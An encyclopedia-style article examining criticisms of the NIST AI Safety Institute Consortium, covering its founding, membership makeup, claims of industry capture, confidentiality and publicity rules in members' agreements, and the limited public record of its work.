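# Criticisms of the NIST AI Safety Institute Consortium: industry influence, secrecy and limited resources

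## What the consortium is and how it was set up

The AI Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC) is a group of more than 280 companies, universities, non-profits and other organizations that work with the US government on methods for measuring AI systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency in the Department of Commerce, called for members in November 2023, launched the group in February 2024 and renamed it the NIST AI Consortium on May 29, 2026. Critics have objected to its membership and to how little of its work the public can see, and have doubted how much it could achieve.

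### A science agency without regulatory powers

NIST is a measurement agency that develops test methods, publishes guidance and helps industry write technical standards. It has no regulatory power, so it cannot license an AI system, fine a developer or order a company to hand over a model for testing. Its guidance is generally voluntary. For example, its best-known AI document, the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, sets out approaches for assessing and managing the risks of an AI system, and an organization may follow all, some or none of it. Such guidance becomes binding only when someone else makes it so, for instance when a customer writes it into a contract.

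On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI, which assigned NIST several tasks. NIST (2023) listed the main ones in its call for consortium members: a companion to the framework, covering generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like); guidance on authenticating human-made content and watermarking AI-made content; benchmarks for evaluating and auditing AI capabilities; and environments for testing AI systems. It said it would "rely heavily on engagement with industry and relevant stakeholders" in this work.

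The government announced the AI Safety Institute on November 1, 2023, during Britain's AI Safety Summit. The consortium's founding notice, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), appeared the next day in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. In it, NIST said it wanted the additional resources and capabilities of outside organizations to meet the requirements of Biden's order. The consortium was therefore designed from the start to depend on outsiders, which critics later complained about.

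### The institute and the consortium

The consortium and the institute do different things, but critics often confuse them. This is easy to do because they shared a name until 2025, NIST housed the consortium under the institute, and Laurie Locascio, then NIST's director, called the consortium a "critical pillar" of the institute.

The AI Safety Institute is a government office that tests models and has its own leaders and technical staff. NIST (2024) announced the leaders the day before it launched the consortium. According to NIST slides on the agency's AI work, the institute's duties under Biden included testing at least two frontier models (the most capable of their day) before their release, writing detailed guidance for developers, and planning cyber, nuclear and radiological tests with the security and energy agencies. The slides list the consortium separately, among NIST's public-private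 partnerships, next to bodies for manufacturing and engineering biology.

The institute still does this kind of work under newer names. It signs voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, such as helping with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, and in 2026 it published its assessment of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The trade outlet MeriTalk describes it as the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models.

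The consortium consists of outside organizations, such as software companies, university laboratories and civil society groups. Their employees meet in working groups with government scientists from the institute and other parts of NIST to work on how to test AI systems, document them and manage their risks. Members may try out test systems and prototypes to improve these methods. The institute itself judges particular companies' models.

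Objections to how the government tests unreleased models, or to its agreements with their developers, concern the institute, while objections to who helps develop guidance concern the consortium. Some objections apply to both, since both depend on NIST's budget and on the willingness of companies to take part, which no law requires.

### What members sign

To join, an organization sends NIST a letter of interest describing the role it would play, its expertise, and the products, data or other technical capabilities it would bring. Under the founding notice, NIST chose among complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis, then asked the organizations it picked to sign a contract called a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA).

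Such an agreement is a standard legal arrangement in the US for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. Both sides contribute, and the laboratory may provide staff, facilities, equipment or intellectual property, but it may not pay the partner. (In federal grant law, "cooperative agreement" means a different contract, one that does provide funding.) Under the founding notice, the consortium's members contribute technical expertise, models, data or products, infrastructure for joint projects, and space for visiting researchers and workshops.

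NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, published in July 2026, explain that membership is open only to legal entities, not individuals, and that NIST screens every applicant. Each organization's cooperative agreement must name everyone who takes part, including anyone who helps only informally. The agreement also governs confidentiality and what members may say in public. NIST may arrange a separate contract for organizations that cannot legally sign a cooperative agreement.

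A cooperative agreement is a research contract and does not make the consortium's output binding. A company that signs one promises to collaborate with NIST and the other participants, without committing to apply the resulting guidance to its own products.

### The five original working groups

At the launch, NIST listed the priorities from Biden's order that the consortium would serve, and the five working groups follow that list almost item for item:

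- Generative AI risk management, which adapted the risk framework to systems that produce text, images and other content.
- Synthetic content, which dealt with watermarks and other means of telling AI-made material from human-made.
- Capability evaluations, or tests of what a model can do, especially where the ability could cause harm.
- Red-teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm.
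- Safety and security, which included safeguards against people who set out to misuse a model.

The founding notice's nine tasks also included guidance on the skills AI workers need and research on how people make sense of AI in different settings, but neither became a separate group.

### From launch to renaming

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the consortium's launch on February 8, 2024, with more than 200 members. NIST called it the largest collection of test and evaluation teams to date. (In its later FAQs the agency dates the start of work to January 2024, a month before the public launch.)

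The members first met in person that December, at the University of Maryland, to review the year's work and plan the next year's. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* (2024) gives the date as December 7 and the membership as more than 290 companies and organizations, plus various state and local governments. *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST's AI Safety Institute* (Werner, 2024), from a participating firm, gives the date as December 3 and says representatives from 280 organizations attended. The firm's date is probably right, since December 7 was a Saturday.

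On January 20, 2025, the day he returned to the presidency, Donald Trump issued an order rescinding Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. NIST had created the consortium to carry out Biden's order, but the consortium continued because NIST had also based it on statutes that remained in force, including the one that authorizes cooperative agreements.

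In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Slides from NIST (2025) describe the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and joint research on commercial AI. The center stayed inside NIST, and the consortium kept "Safety Institute" in its name for almost another year.

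The AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's main statement of AI policy, called for changes to the consortium in July 2025. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, the plan recommended that the consortium bring industry together on a measurement science that would "promote the development of AI", though NIST has described its changes as "mandated" by the plan. At the end of 2024, the consortium was closed to new members and NIST expected to take applications again in 2025. It did not issue the public call until May 29, 2026, ten months after the plan, when it also announced a new name, a wider scope and six task groups to replace the old working groups. Existing members did not have to reapply but had to sign an amendment to their agreements. NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" that August, which suggests that little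 had been happening before then.

The consortium's exact size is unclear. NIST reported more than 200 members in February 2024, more than 290 in December 2024 and more than 280 in May 2026. The later drop could reflect departures or inconsistent counting, since the December figure left out state and local governments and the others may not have. There is slight evidence for departures, because in 2026 NIST sent the amendment to original members "with active CRADAs", which may mean that some agreements had ended.

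### How the stated purpose changed

Since 2023, NIST has kept a sentence in its descriptions of the consortium stating that members will help establish a new measurement science to identify "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics." NIST has twice changed what these techniques and metrics are meant to promote. The table compares the wording in the founding notice, the renaming announcement and the application page for new members, which NIST last updated on October 20, 2026.

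| Date | What the techniques and metrics should promote |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | "development and responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI" |
| May 2026 | "the development and use of AI" |
| October 2026 | "the development of super intelligence (SI)" |

The first change is the important one because it removed the words "responsible", "safe" and "trustworthy", leaving development and use as unqualified goals. In the rest of the announcement, NIST wrote that the consortium would focus on measurement, innovation and adoption, and would promote the use of American AI technology.

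The second change is mostly one of vocabulary. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that on September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. AI developers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, but the government now uses the term for AI that already exists. Agencies have adopted it unevenly, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. At NIST, for example, the consortium is still the NIST AI Consortium, but CAISI has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's role did not change. Its overview page, *Super intelligence*, still describes its guidelines as voluntary and the standards it supports as "voluntary and market-driven".

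The list of expertise that NIST wants from members has changed in the same direction as the consortium's purpose. It had seventeen entries in 2023 and eleven by October 2026. The dropped entries include AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness and red-teaming, and the only new one is security vulnerabilities.

Innovation was among the consortium's aims from the start, so these changes are not a complete break. In the founding notice, NIST gave four reasons for expanding its measurement work: to manage the broad risks of AI, to help protect the public and the planet, to reduce uncertainty in markets, and to encourage "even more extraordinary AI technological innovations". When NIST's deputy director, Craig Burkhardt, explained the 2026 expansion, he used nearly the same sentence but kept only the last reason. The practical work has changed less than the wording. NIST has told members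 that much of their work will continue, and it restarted the old group on chemical and biological security, which most people would consider part of safety.

### What the critics say

The criticisms of the consortium come down to four.

Critics say large technology companies have too much influence in the consortium and can skew the measurement of AI safety toward their own interests, an outcome political scientists call regulatory capture.

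The public cannot see what it does; FedScoop wrote in 2026 that NIST had not publicly shared records of its meetings, goals or accomplishments.

NIST has too little money, and facilities in too poor a state, to run such a body independently of the companies it works with.

Because NIST cannot compel anyone to follow its guidance, the consortium's voluntary work could not do much to make AI safer, however well its members did it.

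## Large companies and who sets the agenda

Companies make up just over half of the consortium's members, and most of the leading American AI model developers belong to it. Critics infer that companies steer the work, but membership alone doesn't establish that. Political scientists have a fairly exact idea of what evidence would show it.

### What would count as capture

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. So a bad policy that officials arrived at on their own isn't capture, and neither is a good policy that companies lobbied for. The definition covers rules that are too weak, the textbook case in which established firms back strict rules to keep newcomers out, and product standards that favor particular firms.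 Of these, product standards are closest to the consortium's work.

The researchers held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, just as the consortium was starting, with anonymous experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. They did not contact anyone then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose models. They showed each interviewee a table of channels through which companies can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI. Agenda-setting came up in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13, influence over academics in 10, and the selective release of information in 9. Seven interviewees mentioned officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives, and seven mentioned influence over the media.

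The form of industry influence that best fits the consortium is agenda-setting, which includes deciding which risks count and how to measure them. One interviewee complained that companies treat demographic variety in generated text and images as the main test of AI ethics, although it captures very little of the harm. Companies could easily have this kind of influence in a body that designs measurements. Control of information matters too, because developers know things about their models that NIST and the other members don't.

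Most interviewees did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence companies had. In the only example involving NIST, an interviewee suggested that companies' many comments on the AI Risk Management Framework might have been a limited case of swamping officials with information.

### Counting the members

NIST's inaugural list has 225 entries for 222 organizations. The non-profit Humane Intelligence appears twice, and two universities each appear twice through separate research centers. The table sorts the organizations by type and does the same for the list that NIST last updated on October 20, 2026.

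| Type of member | Inaugural list, 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 117 (53%) | 97 (52%) |
| Industry bodies | 14 (6%) | 14 (7%) |
| Universities | 36 (16%) | 41 (22%) |
| Non-profits | 52 (23%) | 33 (18%) |
| Government bodies | 3 (1%) | 2 (1%) |
| Total | 222 | 187 |

"Companies" here includes law firms, consultancies and auditors. "Industry bodies" are trade associations and other groups that mainly serve companies. "Non-profits" includes think tanks, independent laboratories, professional societies and non-profit health systems. A few organizations could fit more than one category (MLCommons, which runs AI benchmarks, counts here as an industry body), but moving them changes the totals only slightly.

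Companies and industry bodies together held 59% of the places on both lists. Developers of large general-purpose models are a much smaller group. One reasonable way to identify them is to take the seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments to President Biden in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All seven are on both lists, and they made up 3% of the original members. Adding Apple, Cohere, Databricks, IBM, Nvidia and Stability AI brings the 2024 figure to 13, or 6%. Most of the other companies use AI or sell services around it. They include banks, accounting firms, the tractor maker Deere and the seed company Beck's Superior Hybrids.

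The October 2026 total is far below the figure NIST reported that May, most likely because many existing members hadn't signed the amended agreement, though NIST gives no reason. Non-profit membership fell the most. The civil liberties group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the AFL-CIO's technology institute and the Hispanic civil rights group UnidosUS are no longer listed. Some large companies, including Bank of America and Pfizer, are also missing. The list has gained some non-profits since 2024, such as the World Privacy Forum and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI.

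### Why the count doesn't settle it

The seven developers are a small minority of the consortium's 222 organizations, but they probably have more influence than most other members. A large developer can spare staff for every working group, while a small charity may have one person who does consortium work alongside another job. The developers also have the models that everyone else wants to learn how to test.

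Some large companies are represented in the consortium more than once. Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub are both members. Several leading developers also fund the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that is itself a member. Some of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that the biggest firms have more say than others in what trade associations decide.

Some companies in the consortium have reasons to favor demanding tests, so assuming every company sides with the developers would exaggerate the developers' strength. A bank that buys an AI system wants to know when it fails, and companies that audit AI, such as BABL AI and ORCAA, stand to gain directly from such tests.

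The membership list shows who had access but little about how they used it. It would help to have a record of who attended each working group, who proposed which text and what NIST accepted.

### How NIST chose

More than 600 organizations sent letters of interest by January 15, 2024, according to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023). Just over a third of them became inaugural members. NIST accepted members on a first-come, first-served basis, with no quota for any type of organization and no stated test for commercial interest. It's unclear how many of the others sent incomplete letters, applied too late, or never signed the contract.

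The rule favored organizations that could respond quickly to a Federal Register notice and get their lawyers to approve a research contract. Large companies are good at both, though nothing in this suggests that NIST itself favored them. NIST used the same rule again in 2026.

NIST's *A USAISI Workshop*, a set of slides from November 2023, explains that all members sign the same agreement, so Google has no more formal rights than the New York Public Library. Under the agreement, NIST also keeps final authority over the working groups and steering committees, so members can't outvote it. This is a good answer to the claim that companies formally run the consortium, but a weaker one to the worry about agenda-setting, because officials can make every decision themselves and still choose among options that companies framed for them.

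### The Society and Technology group

The most specific complaint about the agenda comes from Serena Oduro, a policy manager at Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology and was one of the consortium's original members. *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable* (Oduro, 2025) describes how NIST proposed a working group on Society and Technology at a public workshop held on November 17, 2023, to plan the consortium. Oduro asked NIST to have every group address civil society's concerns, because bias and discrimination also arise in evaluation, red-teaming and synthetic content. NIST did not take up the request. By the time the consortium started, the Society and Technology group had become Safety and Security, a change Oduro calls "an early harbinger" of a conflict between AI safety work and attention to harms that affect the public.

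NIST's slides from that day confirm the part about the proposal. They show four groups: generative AI, synthetic content, evaluating AI capabilities, and Society and Technology. Red-teaming was then a topic within the evaluation group and later became its own group. But the slides list only two topics for Society and Technology, "Standards" and "Operationalize the AI RMF" (the risk management framework), and neither mentions bias or discrimination. The change therefore removed the group where civil society groups could most naturally have raised their concerns, but there's no sign that NIST had planned a program of research on discrimination and then cancelled it.

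Oduro doesn't say that companies brought this about, and the timing makes it hard to blame them as consortium members, since NIST had not yet announced any members. Companies could have lobbied NIST separately, but no evidence of that has come out. The reason may be more mundane, since NIST seems to have organized the groups around its assignments from Biden's order, and "society and technology" wasn't among the priorities it listed at the launch.

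So this was most likely the government's choice, and it disappointed civil society. Companies may still have influenced it earlier. They made voluntary commitments in July 2023, three months before Biden's order, and the measures they later reported under those commitments included testing models before release and labeling AI-made content. Both became subjects of the consortium's work. One of the experts in the capture study said that voluntary commitments like these set the agenda for regulation. The overlap fits that view but is weak evidence for it, because many people outside industry also wanted testing and labeling.

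Disagreement over scope continued after the groups were settled. In February 2024, Data & Society (2024) urged NIST to use sociotechnical methods, which study an AI system together with the people and institutions around it, and argued that purely quantitative evaluation can miss discrimination. That September, academics and advocates met the leaders of the AI Safety Institute. According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024), they asked the institute to cover harms from AI already in use and to include smaller companies in safety discussions, "rather than focusing solely on large technology companies". These requests concerned the institute, not the consortium, but several organizations at the meeting, including Data & Society and the National Fair Housing Alliance, belonged to the consortium too.

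### Two opposite charges

In 2024, Bruce Schneier, a security expert who teaches at the Harvard Kennedy School, criticized big technology companies' influence over US AI policy as a whole. "They're not being leaned on," he said in TechTarget's *Fears grow about big tech guiding U.S. AI policy*. "They're actually making the rules." He compared this to letting ax murderers write the laws on murder. US AI policy then relied on voluntary commitments because Congress had passed no AI law. The article mentions the consortium only briefly, alongside a Homeland Security advisory board that included several technology executives.

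The charge applies only partly to the consortium, because its members don't write laws. Companies there could still influence which tests count and what a good result looks like, which matters if a law or contract later adopts those tests and criteria. Another of the article's complaints doesn't fit the consortium well, since it had dozens of small firms. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, objected that the Homeland Security board had nobody from smaller AI companies.

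The complaint from the right was nearly the opposite. In October 2024 more than 60 organizations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, asked Congress to give the AI Safety Institute a basis in law. Paul Winfree, who had worked on budget policy in Trump's first administration, called this "classic regulatory capture" in the National Review article *How the Biden-Harris Administration Created an Unlawful AI Regulatory Agency*. He argued that the companies were choosing their own regulator and could use it to stifle competition.

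Winfree was writing about the institute, and he described the letter inaccurately. He wrote that the companies wanted the agency "empowered to regulate their industry". ITI, a technology trade association, and ARI, an advocacy group for responsible AI, organized the letter (ITI and ARI, 2024). Its signatories asked for legislation and resources for an institute "focused on research and development" and on testing models before release, but not for licensing or enforcement powers. They also included Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, and Encode Justice, a youth group that campaigns for AI regulation, neither of which has an obvious interest in protecting Google from competitors.

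The companies' support is still a reason to examine the institute closely. They may have supported it because it was useful, because it was mild, or because they hoped it would prevent something stricter. The last possibility is closer to what most experts in the capture study feared, which was that industry would get weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to shape competition. Schneier's worry is therefore the more common one among these experts, though that doesn't show it has come true.

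### The case for letting companies in

NIST has been open about wanting companies involved. At the consortium's launch, NIST director Laurie Locascio argued that an open and inclusive process improves the guidance and helps "to increase buy-in so that it is widely implemented", according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Press Briefing*. Buy-in matters because voluntary guidance has no effect if companies ignore it. But this dependence also gives companies leverage, even without lobbying, because NIST has a reason to avoid tests they would refuse to adopt.

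The Federation of American Scientists (2024), itself a member, drew on a letter it had signed to argue instead that many businesses that want to use AI lack the means to develop their own tests. It said these businesses benefit from a place where standards are developed with companies "of all sizes" and other interested parties present. On this view, excluding industry would hurt the smaller users of AI most, since the largest developers can write their own tests anyway. Wei and colleagues also consider some industry participation desirable, because companies have expertise that governments lack.

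Defenders can also point to the critics NIST admitted. EPIC and Data & Society were both on the first member list, along with the Center for Democracy and Technology and several civil rights groups. Their presence makes it harder to call the consortium an industry club, but it doesn't show that NIST acted on their advice, and some of them have kept pressing NIST from outside. In March 2026, for example, 18 civil society organizations submitted a public comment on NIST's draft guidance for testing language models, according to EPIC (2026). They praised the attempt to create consistent standards but asked NIST to make civil rights principles explicit requirements in the guidance. The National Fair Housing Alliance, which led the effort, is still a consortium member but apparently didn't think membership was enough.

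### Capture or a change of government?

The removal of "safe" and "trustworthy" from the consortium's purpose at first looks like the best evidence that industry got its way. Oduro interprets the wider change at NIST similarly, saying the administration has given industry a seat "beside the throne" and disregards academia and civil society.

However, the sequence of events suggests that the White House set the agenda. In January 2025 Trump ordered that AI systems be free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". By March, according to Smith (2025), NIST had removed safety and fairness from its list of wanted expertise and sent its partners new instructions that prioritized "reducing ideological bias". The earlier agreement had encouraged researchers to identify discriminatory behavior in models. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford,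 2025) also traces the change to the president's directive.

The leading developers had not publicly asked for safety to be dropped. Only months earlier, they had urged Congress to fund an institute that would test "the resilience and safety of AI systems". They may have wanted something else in private, and the experts interviewed in early 2024 said that companies were already telling officials that regulation would make America lose its race with China. The new administration makes much the same argument, and may have taken it from the companies or may simply agree with them.

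The second half of the definition, that industry influence is the cause, therefore remains unproven. The first half is also in dispute, because supporters of the new policy think that faster development and adoption serve the public. The record does show that the consortium closely follows the priorities of whoever is president. NIST tells applicants that activities may change with "current NIST and U.S. Government priorities".

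The new task groups show the effect on the subjects Oduro cared about. One has "bias effects" in its name, but NIST says it works on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, and doesn't list discrimination against people. The group's stated aim is to make language models dependable for intelligence analysis.

Another of the consortium's groups may give companies a better chance to influence standards than they had before. It will write "zero drafts", early versions of standards for testing AI, and pass them to the private standards bodies that finish them. Wei and colleagues list influence over such bodies as one channel of industry capture, and one of their interviewees suggested that some companies might already be deliberately slowing the work of AI standards committees. NIST has the final say over the consortium's groups but not over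 those committees.

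## What members may disclose and what the public can see

When NIST was recruiting the consortium's first members, it promised in its FAQs that the work "will be open and transparent". In the same sentence, it described the consortium as a hub where interested parties would build a measurement science for trustworthy and responsible AI. NIST's page for new applicants, last updated in October 2026, still describes the hub but omits the words "open and transparent".

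NIST never explained whether the promise covered the meetings, the drafts or only the finished guidance. The contract that members signed treats these differently.

### The 2023 agreement

NIST's template for the cooperative agreement dates from December 2023, and its main terms on secrecy run from clause 4.1 to clause 4.5.

Clause 4.1 protects a member's proprietary information, meaning confidential scientific, business or financial information developed at private expense. For example, if a developer shows NIST how its safety filters work so that a group can design a test for them, NIST has to keep those details confidential. The clause makes an exception for the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request a federal agency's records.

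Clause 4.2 covers information that members share with each other. The consortium needs this term because its members include direct competitors, and a small company might otherwise hesitate to describe its methods in front of Google and Microsoft.

Clause 4.3 preserves whistleblowers' rights, so an employee who learns of fraud, for instance, can still report it to the proper authorities. The clause is a safeguard against misconduct and is unlikely to help someone who merely thinks a working group has chosen a bad method.

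Clause 4.5, which matters most for the public, bars members from disclosing results until NIST publishes the collective results of the work. Members get 30 days to review those results before publication. The 30-day limit doesn't apply to how long NIST takes to finish, so members could wait a long time if a project stalled.

There are good reasons for some delay. Early test results are often wrong, and a member that published first could pass off a draft as NIST's position. Publishing details of tests for chemical or biological misuse could also be dangerous. But the delay makes it harder for members to challenge a group's direction, because they have to argue in private while NIST can still change course and can go public only when the work is finished.

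Clause 5.1 dedicates the results to the public domain once NIST publishes them, so a start-up or a foreign government can use a consortium test without paying or asking permission. This gives the public more than the law requires. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 3710a*, which authorizes cooperative agreements, requires a federal laboratory to offer its partner the option of an exclusive license, within an agreed field, to inventions that the laboratory's employees help make. A partner may also keep the title to inventions that its own employees make alone.

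The 2023 agreement therefore supports the promise of openness for finished results, but it does much less to help anyone learn how a group reached them.

### What the law lets NIST withhold

The law requires some of this secrecy. The same statute forbids disclosure of trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that a partner supplies under a cooperative agreement. The ban has no time limit. It defines the protected information by reference to an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act, so a journalist who requested a developer's trade secrets from NIST would normally not receive them. The exception in clause 4.1 is therefore much narrower than it looks.

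The agreement's definition of proprietary information includes scientific information, while the statute mentions only trade secrets and commercial or financial information. This difference may matter more for members that have no business secrets. A charity's unpublished survey data, for example, might be confidential under the agreement without being "commercial" in the legal sense. NIST might then have to release it on request, depending largely on how broadly a court interpreted the word.

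The statute has a second rule for information that the joint research produces. If the information would have counted as a trade secret or confidential business information had it come from a partner, the laboratory's director may protect it for up to five years, including from freedom-of-information requests. Since 2021, an agency has been able to extend the protection to a total of 30 years for information that could need the extra time to reach the market, such as nuclear technology. But the director doesn't have to protect the information, and protecting the consortium's results would fit badly with their dedication to the public domain.

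Neither rule gives NIST a reason to withhold the ordinary records of a working group. Meeting dates aren't trade secrets, and lists of the organizations that attended, agendas and summaries of rejected options usually aren't either. If a developer had described an unreleased model, NIST could remove that passage and publish the rest. NIST might have other legal grounds for withholding some of these records, but protecting members' secrets explains only a small part of what the public can't see.

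### One approved statement

In July 2026 NIST told members that the amended cooperative agreement limits what they can say publicly about the renamed consortium to one approved statement. NIST was answering a question about whether an organization could write "Member NIST AI Consortium" on LinkedIn or post that it was excited to join.

In the approved statement, the member gives its name and says it is collaborating with NIST to establish a new measurement science. It also says that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium or endorse any product or service used, and refers readers to two Federal Register notices. "Any further public statements should not be made," NIST wrote. It promised "appropriate action" if it learned of members going beyond the approved language, but did not specify what that action would be.

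NIST also said that members may reshare published information on social media, "but only if the original source is NIST". Taken literally, this lets a member repost NIST's announcement of the new name but not FedScoop's article about it. Members planning to publish an outside piece, such as an op-ed, should send NIST the draft, according to the same guidance. The staff who deal with members then work with "the PAO", presumably the public affairs office, to "review and clear the request". NIST set no deadline for this review. It also gave no grounds for refusing a piece, so members can't tell whether the reviewers look only for confidential information and factual errors or also for criticism.

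The rule is most likely meant to stop companies from using NIST's name to sell products, which would explain the sentence about endorsement. That's a reasonable aim for an agency whose reputation depends on neutrality. A company that advertised its chatbot as approved by a NIST consortium would mislead its customers. But the rule also covers a charity that wants to report that its task group ignored discrimination. NIST could have banned only claims of endorsement and left members free to describe and criticize the work.

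Members used to speak more freely. BABL AI, an auditing firm, published its own account of the first plenary in December 2024. In 2025 Serena Oduro of Data & Society described how the proposed Society and Technology group disappeared. Both pieces go well beyond the approved statement, and a member would now have to ask NIST before publishing something similar.

The approved statement also reflects the change in the consortium's purpose. The founding notice referred to "safe and trustworthy AI", but members must now write that the new measurement science will promote the "innovative and secure development and use of AI". The word "secure" partly preserves the older language, but a civil rights group that joined to work on trustworthy AI now has to describe its participation in terms of innovation and security, or not describe it publicly.

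### A flaw in a draft test

Suppose a small charity belongs to a group drafting a test of whether chatbots refuse dangerous requests. The draft uses only English prompts. When the charity tries the same prompts in Spanish, several models that passed in English give harmful answers. The table shows what the charity could do about this under the 2023 clauses and under the July 2026 rules, assuming the amendment left the older clauses in place.

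| What the charity wants to do | 2023 clauses | July 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Tell NIST and the rest of its group | Yes, at once | Yes, at once |
| Tell a journalist while the test is still a draft | No, because NIST has not published the results | No, for the same reason |
| Object during the 30-day review | Yes, but privately | Yes, but privately |
| Publish a critique of the group's work after NIST publishes the test | Clause 4.5 no longer prevents it | Only if NIST clears the text |
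| Repost a newspaper article about the flaw after publication | Clause 4.5 no longer prevents it | No, because NIST is not the original source |
| Publish separate research on English-only tests, without mentioning the consortium | Probably yes | Probably yes |

Under either set of rules, the charity can immediately raise the problem with the people best placed to fix it. If they agree, the confidentiality terms do little harm and the public gets a better test. But if they disagree, perhaps because testing in more languages would cost too much, NIST has the final say over the group, and the charity can't appeal to outside experts while the test is still a draft.

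Under the 2023 clauses, the member could at least make the disagreement public later, explaining that it had warned the group about Spanish and describing the results NIST had published. It would still have to leave out other members' proprietary information, such as details of an unreleased model that a company had lent for the experiment. Under the 2026 rules, it would need clearance from NIST, the agency whose decision it was criticizing, to publish the same account.

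The 2026 rules cover what members say about the consortium. As the last row of the table indicates, they don't appear to stop members from criticizing AI companies, publishing research they did elsewhere or commenting on NIST's draft guidance, as the National Fair Housing Alliance and 17 other organizations did in March 2026. An outsider could read such a comment without learning that a member had raised the same objection in a task group, even if one had done so without success.

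Whistleblower rights would probably not help the charity, since choosing a cheap test isn't misconduct. They could matter if, for example, an employee found that someone had falsified the Spanish results.

### An amendment the public can't read

NIST doesn't seem to have published the amendment, and its joining page says it offers the template for new agreements only to "qualifying applicants". That restriction alone proves little, because the Federal Register (2023) notice inviting the first members included the same condition, and the 2023 template is public anyway. But for now, outsiders know the 2026 terms mainly through NIST's FAQs. They can't check whether the ban on further statements is as broad in the contract as in the guidance, or whether NIST changed the clauses on whistleblowers, publication and the public domain.

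No member seems to have objected in public to the new rules. This is weak evidence that members accept them, because those that signed the amendment could hardly object without making the kind of statement it restricts. Some members may well be content. Being limited to one approved statement is a minor inconvenience for a large company that joined to follow the technical work, but it is a greater constraint on an advocacy group, which does much of its work through public argument.

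The publicity rule may also partly explain why the membership list had shrunk by October 2026. Some organizations may have refused to sign the amendment because of it, but none has given that reason. Slow legal review or a loss of interest would explain the decline just as well.

### What NIST has published

When NIST announced the new name in May 2026, FedScoop reported that the consortium's activities had been unclear since its founding because NIST had shared no records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments.

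This description of the records is largely accurate, but NIST had published a little about the consortium's goals and accomplishments. In its notice of the December 2024 plenary, NIST named the five subjects the consortium was working on and briefly described three pieces of work that members had presented, on voluntary risk reporting, chemical and biological misuse, and safeguards. It had also published the consortium's membership list.

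The notice is still closer to a press release than to a record of the meeting. NIST gave no agenda or attendee list and described no disagreements. It announced in the headline that the meeting would "Outline Research Priorities for 2025" but listed none in the text. The organizations that had joined to influence those priorities presumably heard them at the meeting, while everyone else had to wait for the guidance.

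NIST published somewhat more after FedScoop's article. The July 2026 FAQs describe the aims of all six task groups, including the standards drafts and documentation templates that two of them are supposed to produce. But NIST tells applicants that the complete list of ongoing activities, "with its goals and outcomes", will go to members. The public gets only the general descriptions, so it will have trouble telling whether a group met its goals or replaced them.

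NIST publishes its finished guidance and often asks for comments on drafts, so an outside expert can find a technical mistake in a published test without having seen the meetings. It's much harder to find out whether one company talked the group out of a more demanding test, because the published version may not mention the alternative. That was the main worry about agenda-setting, and NIST could address much of it by publishing short minutes with the trade secrets removed.

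### The House letter of December 2023

Lawmakers complained about secrecy at NIST's AI Safety Institute before the consortium had started work. On December 14, 2023, six members of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST director Laurie Locascio about research awards that the institute planned to make. The committee's Republican chair, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, led the effort.

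A Politico report, *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, explains what alarmed lawmakers. Lucas's spokesperson said NIST staff told the committee's staff on November 2 that the agency planned to give AI safety grants to two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. NIST then failed to mention the plan at its public session on November 17 or at a briefing for congressional staff on December 11.

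On the same day, November 2, NIST published its call for consortium members in the Federal Register, with instructions any organization could follow. So the letter is evidence of a transparency problem at NIST, but not in how the consortium recruited its members. The awards couldn't have come through the consortium's cooperative agreements, because a laboratory may not pay its partners under such agreements.

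The letter didn't name the intended recipients. Two people with knowledge of the matter told Politico that one was the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had advised on Biden's AI order. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a funder associated with the effective altruism movement. Critics of that movement think it puts too much weight on hypothetical AI catastrophes. Neither NIST nor the committee confirmed that RAND was involved.

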